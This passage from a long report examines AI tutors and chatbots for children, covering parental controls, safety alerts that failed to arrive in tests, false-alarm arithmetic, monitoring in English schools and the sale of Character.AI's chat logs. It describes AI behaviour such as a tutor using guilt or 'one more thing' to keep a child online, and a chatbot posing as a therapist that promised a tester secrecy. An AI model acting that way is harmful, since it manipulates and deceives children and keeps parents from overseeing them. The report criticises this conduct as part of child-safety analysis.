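Ello's stated policy is consistent with this. Adams writes that the company would count it a bigger success to teach a child twice as much in half the time than to have her spend longer with the tutor. She also writes that educators and clinicians on its staff judge the tutor by reading transcripts of real sessions. An outsider could check the policy by asking which metrics the company uses to decide whether to keep a new feature.

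The safer measures have weaknesses too. An operator paid for gains per hour might neglect children who learn slowly, so it should report their results separately. A tutor could also raise test scores by frightening children into practising. The operator therefore also needs to count the tutor's manipulative lines directly. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is a starting point. It tests ten models with adults and with teenagers aged 13 to 17, and marks a model down for claiming feelings, expressing longing, encouraging secrecy from parents or urging the user to come back.

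The operator should run such tests on the finished tutor, using the same screen Nora uses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that most evaluations send messages straight to the model. The sycophancy they measure may therefore differ from what Nora sees.

### Teachers use charm too

A reasonable objection is that good human teachers do much of what these rules forbid. They joke, praise generously, and let a class see that they are disappointed. A child may work hard all year to please a teacher she adores. If this is acceptable from a human teacher, it seems odd to forbid it to an AI tutor.

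Charm holds up fairly well against the three questions. Nora can see that a joke about a biscuit is a joke, it keeps her attention on the eighths, and she can ignore it. A show of disappointment does not hold up, because a teacher who looks disappointed usually is, and Wren cannot be. Wren can still give Nora the facts behind a teacher's disappointment: "You stopped after two of the five. The last three are where the bottom numbers change."

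The teacher's situation also differs. Her pay doesn't depend on Nora staying another ten minutes, and the bell ends the lesson whether or not Nora is enjoying it. If a remark hurts, the teacher may see it in the child's face and put it right. She also can't test a dozen ways of expressing sadness on thousands of children and keep the one that works best. A private tutor who charges by the hour is closer to Wren's operator because he profits if the child keeps needing him, so sensible parents watch whether the child is improving.

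Some teachers do manipulate children. "After everything I've done for this class" appeals to guilt, and a public chart of who has finished puts pressure on the slowest children. Both tactics are objectionable by the three questions, whether a teacher or Wren uses them, so the fact that teachers use them does not excuse Wren for doing the same.

A tutor can safely use curiosity as a good teacher does, by telling Nora what is coming and letting her go. For example, it can say, "Next time, we'll find out what happens when the bottom numbers don't match." If it says "Before you go, one more thing" after she has decided to leave, it is using the same curiosity to keep her at the screen.

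## Whether parents and teachers can supervise

An adult sitting beside Nora would notice if Wren kept prolonging the conversation. Usually no adult is there, so her parents and teachers depend on what the software reports. For a warning to reach them, the operator has to know that the user is a child, link her account to the right adult, pick out the few conversations that matter, and alert someone who can act. If any of these steps fails, no warning arrives, and parents will usually assume that all is well.

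### Establishing who is a child

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A typed date of birth is easy to fake. California's law uses an age signal from a phone or computer, and Ambrose proposes a similar child flag, but these stop working when a child borrows another device. Scanning a face or an identity document is harder to cheat but burdens adults too.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that OpenAI estimates a user's age with a machine-learning model, based on the age of the account, the hours and patterns of use, the topics of conversation and the age the user has stated. If the model estimates that a user is a teenager, ChatGPT should switch to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. An adult misclassified as a teenager can regain full access through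 Persona, an outside company that checks documents and biometrics, according to El Destape's *Cómo funciona el modo para adolescentes de ChatGPT*.

The Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested this with accounts it had registered to adults. None of them switched in repeated tests over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A test account has little history, so the model may do better with a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year. But it shouldn't need a year of history when a user has just said she is 13. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it alone controls its results.

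Wren's operator knows that its users are children, but it still has to give the model each child's age and check that the parent is an adult. If a 12-year-old can use a second email address to open a "parent" account and approve her own settings, the controls don't protect her. Schools avoid most of these problems because they know their pupils' ages and hand out the accounts themselves.

### What parents can control

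A parent who links an account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can set quiet hours, schedule study mode, turn off voice conversations, and restrict images and graphic content, but can't read the conversations. Nield points out in *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* that the teenager can break the link. Anyone can also use ChatGPT in a browser without an account. OpenAI applies its under-18 limits there by default, but the parent's settings and alerts don't apply.

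Google offers parents fewer choices. They can turn Gemini on or off through Family Link, Google's service for managing a child's account. General screen-time limits also cover it. Google adds its own protections for under-18s, including one meant to stop Gemini from taking on a persona.

| Product | What a parent can change | What a parent can see | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | Hours, study times, voice, images, some filters | Warnings in limited high-risk situations | The teenager can unlink or sign out |
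| Gemini | On or off, plus general screen time | No chats through the Gemini control | Little between allowing and forbidding it |
| Khanmigo | Whether the child has access | Full chat logs, and emails about flagged messages | Somebody has to read the logs |
| Many talking toys | Filters and time limits | Conversation history, usage, "insights" about the child | Late alerts and incomplete transcripts |

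Some controls are easy to bypass. El Destape reports that teenagers cannot switch off study hours, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that users could leave them by deleting the prefix "@study" from the message box. A button labelled "Show me the answer" also let testers skip the tutoring.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Toys* found no better results with three talking companion toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, tested with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. "Real-time" notifications of risky content arrived after a significant delay, and the transcripts shown to parents were missing words, with no explanation. The apps also drew unreliable conclusions about the child. For example, a girl who asks a toy about dinosaurs all week may love dinosaurs, or she may have learned that it answers those questions well.

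There appears to be no public figure for how many parents have turned on the controls in ChatGPT or Gemini. The nearest evidence is about attitudes. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) surveyed 1,003 American teenagers who use chatbots and 1,002 parents of such teenagers. Of the parents, 88% said they were responsible for their teenager's safety with chatbots, 90% said they had talked about it at least once in the past year, and 89% thought warnings about concerning questions would be helpful.

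A parent can give all three answers without having linked an account, and most parents like to think they are careful. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent's account and the share still linked three months later. Until companies publish such figures, it is safer to assume that many children have only the default settings.

### Alerts that did not arrive

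ChatGPT's parent alerts are the most closely tested. In the Institute's assessment, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received a warning. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. In total, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

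OpenAI disputes the result. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it suggested that most of the testing may have been finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the tests would not show whether alerts work as designed. They would still show that alerts may not work immediately after a parent links the accounts, which matters because a parent may link them on the same evening she becomes worried.

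Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a second test, which allowed for some delay. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds. Researchers linked each one to a parent account, left it alone for at least a day, and then asked 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parent accounts got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts got nothing, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests.

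Nobody was told about the conversations on eating disorders, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the researchers don't apply their method consistently across AI products.

Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often alerts fail. But the day's wait makes slow activation a less convincing explanation, and two families with the same settings got different protection. The cause is hard to find from outside. Software looks for signs that a teenager may hurt herself, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent, and the parent receives a warning but not the conversation. The software may have missed the American account, which would call for a better detector, or a reviewer may have seen it and decided against an alert, which would call for better instructions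 to staff.

Wren's operator could at least let parents test whether alerts reach them. When Nora's mother links her account, she would press a button to send a sample alert to her phone. The test would catch a wrong address, a blocked notification or a control that hasn't yet taken effect, but it wouldn't prove that the detector works.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when few children are in distress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in distress, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 9 pupils who are in distress and about 50 (5% of 990) who are not. The school gets about 59 alerts, and fewer than one in six is correct.

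The operator can make the detector less sensitive, or have a trained reader review alerts before they reach the school. The table adds two invented alternatives and assumes each alert takes ten minutes to read properly.

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Distressed pupils missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | About 50 | 1 | About 10 hours |
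| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 7 | About 10 | 3 | About 3 hours |
| The first detector, then a reader who dismisses 80% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | About 8 | About 10 | About 2 | About 10 hours, mostly the reader's |

The children are better off with the reader, but someone has to pay for her ten hours. She is also a stranger reading what they wrote in confidence.

A detector that classifies each message separately does much worse. If 1,000 pupils each send 40 messages a day, and the detector wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless messages, the school gets about 40 false alerts a day. Over 200 school days, if the errors were independent, almost every pupil would be wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^8,000, or 99.97%). A school therefore can't learn much from a supplier's accuracy figure until the supplier explains whether it was calculated per message, per conversation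 or per pupil.

In an English school, high-risk alerts go to the safeguarding lead, who usually has other duties. If 50 of her last 59 alerts were about song lyrics and homework on *Romeo and Juliet*, she may start to skim them. At home, often no one checks the alerts before parents see them, so about 50 families would get a frightening message for no reason, and some of those parents would turn the alerts off.

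A false alert usually leads to an awkward conversation and may make the child type less next time, but if an alert is missed or late, a child may die. Lateness is easy to overlook because the system seems to have worked. If a child writes something alarming at six on Friday evening and the safeguarding lead opens her email at eight on Monday morning, the alert has gone unread for 62 hours. The operator should therefore set a low threshold for alerts about suicide, self-harm and abuse, accept the false alarms, and employ people to read those alerts whenever children can use the tutor. Signs of loneliness or growing attachment can have a higher threshold and wait for a weekly report.

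### What English schools should receive

The Department for Education's standards in *Generative AI* set out a fuller monitoring system than any of the consumer controls. Under these standards, the product should log what pupils type and what it replies. It should alert staff when a pupil tries to reach harmful content or discloses something suggesting a safeguarding problem. When it blocks something, it should tell the pupil why in language she can follow.

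A school has to enter its safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and the product should confirm them before activation. High-risk alerts then go to that person within an "agreed timescale". The Department doesn't say how long that should be, so a school buying Wren should specify in the contract how alerts will be handled at weekends and in August.

Besides dangerous words, a product should detect a sudden increase in requests for help, spikes in use at night, phrases such as "no one will help", and repeated refusal to end a session. To detect emotional dependence, it should also look for repeated greetings, long conversations and disclosures about family or feelings. When it detects distress, it can first point the pupil to support pages, and flag more serious cases to the safeguarding lead. The lead should also be told about worrying patterns or disclosures that suggest dependence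 or a possible safeguarding concern.

Teachers receive milder reports. These give figures on each pupil's time and cognitive offloading, and describe her personal and emotional engagement, including the kind of information she shared but not its content.

For Nora, a week's report might read: "Nora used the tutor for 95 minutes over five days. She asked for the answer six times and received it once. She made four personal remarks, mostly about friendships, compared with none last week." Her teacher would not learn what Jess did, but she would know enough to sit next to Nora and ask how things are going, which is probably the best use of the report.

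This compromise can still reveal private information about a child. The word "friendships" is harmless, but "family" or "health" beside her name discloses something, and a teacher who knows the household may guess the rest. The signs are also ambiguous, because a polite child may say hello to Wren every time she opens it, and the software may count this as repeated greetings. Teachers should treat the report as a reason to talk to a child and never as a finding about her.

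Schools also have to take much of this on trust, because suppliers assess themselves. In *Purple Mash AI*, for instance, the British education company 2Simple rates its own product "Aligned" on monitoring and mentions detailed logging, real-time notifications and teacher oversight. These claims may be accurate, and a school can check the important one, real-time notifications, by typing an agreed alarming sentence from a dummy pupil's account at seven in the evening and timing how long the alert takes to reach the safeguarding lead.

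### Privacy, and danger at home

Children should know that adults may see what they write. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, says in its code for online services that companies should tell children clearly when someone is monitoring them. However, a child who knows this may keep quiet about what matters most. Secret monitoring would catch more at first, but the first alert would reveal it, and the child would then have good reason never to confide in the program, or perhaps the adult, again.

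In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 84% of teenagers said they would be okay with a parent checking their chatbot history. But agreeing in a survey is easier than handing over a real conversation, and the rest could include those with the most to fear from a parent. For example, a father who reads his 15-year-old daughter's chatbot history and finds she has asked whether she might be gay could endanger her, even if she was safe before.

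Parental supervision fails most badly when the danger is at home. Suppose Nora tells Wren that she is frightened of her mother's boyfriend. If the parents' app displays full transcripts, he may read her words on her mother's phone. A vague alert such as "Nora may need support" is hardly safer, because it could lead him to ask her what she has been saying.

A tutor sold to families has no safeguarding lead, so its operator needs trained staff who can withhold the usual alert to parents and contact the child-protection authorities. These staff must see every remark that suggests a child is in danger from someone in the household, because nobody can tell at the outset whether the home is safe.

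Removing the dangerous lines from the transcript wouldn't protect Nora, because a parent could notice the unexplained gap on Tuesday evening and suspect she had said something. The operator could instead show every parent only the problems, the child's answers and Wren's hints. No child's remarks about home would appear in that view, so a parent couldn't infer anything from their absence.

### Transcripts, summaries and alerts at different ages

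A full transcript is the most complete record, but it is a poor way to discover a problem because no parent will read all 8,000 replies that Wren sends Nora in a year. Transcripts are most useful after something else has raised a concern. Summaries are short enough to read, but a language model usually writes them and may leave out the one sentence that mattered. If the detector works, threshold alerts reveal the least about an ordinary child and require the least effort from a parent.

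| Age | Full transcript | Summary | Threshold alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Lets an adult notice strange replies that the child would accept, but unsafe if the danger is at home | Useful for schoolwork | Essential, since the child may not know that she needs help |
| 8 to 12 | Hard to justify as a routine, because children this age begin to have confidences | Probably the best everyday tool, if it covers time and schoolwork only | Essential, with a trained reader choosing which adult to tell |
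| 13 to 15 | Likely to drive the teenager to another app | Acceptable if she sees the same summary | Serious danger only, and she should know what triggers it |
| 16 and 17 | Only if she chooses to share it | Only if she chooses to share it | Danger to life, or abuse |

These boundaries are judgements, and no experiment seems to have compared the three methods at different ages. They fall between the views of parents who wanted broad oversight of companion programs and experts who preferred cautious escalation. The youngest group is the hardest case. Somebody has to check what the program says to a six-year-old, but trained staff could do that by reading a random sample of conversations, without giving anyone at home a copy.

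### Stored conversations as a hazard

All of these methods require the operator to keep what children say, at least for a while. This is dangerous in itself, because a toy's record of private conversations can help a parent supervise her child but is also worth stealing. Talking toys may collect voice recordings, transcripts and details of behaviour from a child's bedroom, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that some pass such data to other companies. In 2026, children's chats with Bondu toys were exposed.

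A company may also try to sell its users' conversations. After filing for bankruptcy in October 2026, Character.AI put its platform up for sale. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the original package included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included the risk scores the company had given to flagged users, including scores meant to protect distressed teenagers.

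Users had reason to expect otherwise, since the company's privacy policy said it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, promised a tester that whatever she shared would stay between them.

Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any such sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). On 2 December, Character.AI chose a new company, Smirks and Pangs, to buy its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A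 judge still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 December.

Character.AI now says that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer (Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). This would protect only the children whom the company identifies as under 18. If a 14-year-old claimed to be 20, her conversations could be transferred with the adults'. The company holds both declared and inferred ages (the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*), and the risk depends largely on which it uses.

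Wren's operator would do best to keep little data that it could sell. It could keep the record of Nora's work on fractions, hold flagged exchanges in a separate safety log, and delete everything else after perhaps 30 days. Staff could then still review the previous few weeks after an alert, and the policy fits the Department for Education's instruction to store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding.

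American law takes a similar approach for younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs how companies handle the personal information of children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, enforces it. The agency's first overhaul of the COPPA rule since 2013 took effect on 23 June 2025. The new rule requires a parent's opt-in consent for targeted advertising and tightens the limits on keeping data and sharing it with third parties, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*. Nora is nine, so COPPA covers her. It would not cover a 14-year-old who had told a "therapist" character about self-harm. That child's protection would depend largely on state law.

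The FTC also has an inquiry into companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain within 45 days how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers (PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*). Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* lists further questions, including how the companies enforce age limits and whether they share what users tell the chatbot.

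In March 2026 Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter to the FTC's chairman that supported the inquiry and urged action against any maker of AI toys that deceives parents. According to the letter, sellers often claim educational benefits without evidence. Another FTC investigation, of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, became public on 30 September, but it concerns consumer harm in general, including harm from AI systems that escape control (The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*).

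By early December 2026, the FTC appeared to have published no findings from the companion inquiry, more than a year after it sent the orders. The FTC asked the companies about much of what parents cannot find out for themselves. Bitdefender reports that the companies had to supply statistics on sensitive conversations involving minors and describe, by age group, the protections they had tested or introduced. If the FTC published even the totals, parents could begin to judge how many worrying conversations might take place without their being notified.
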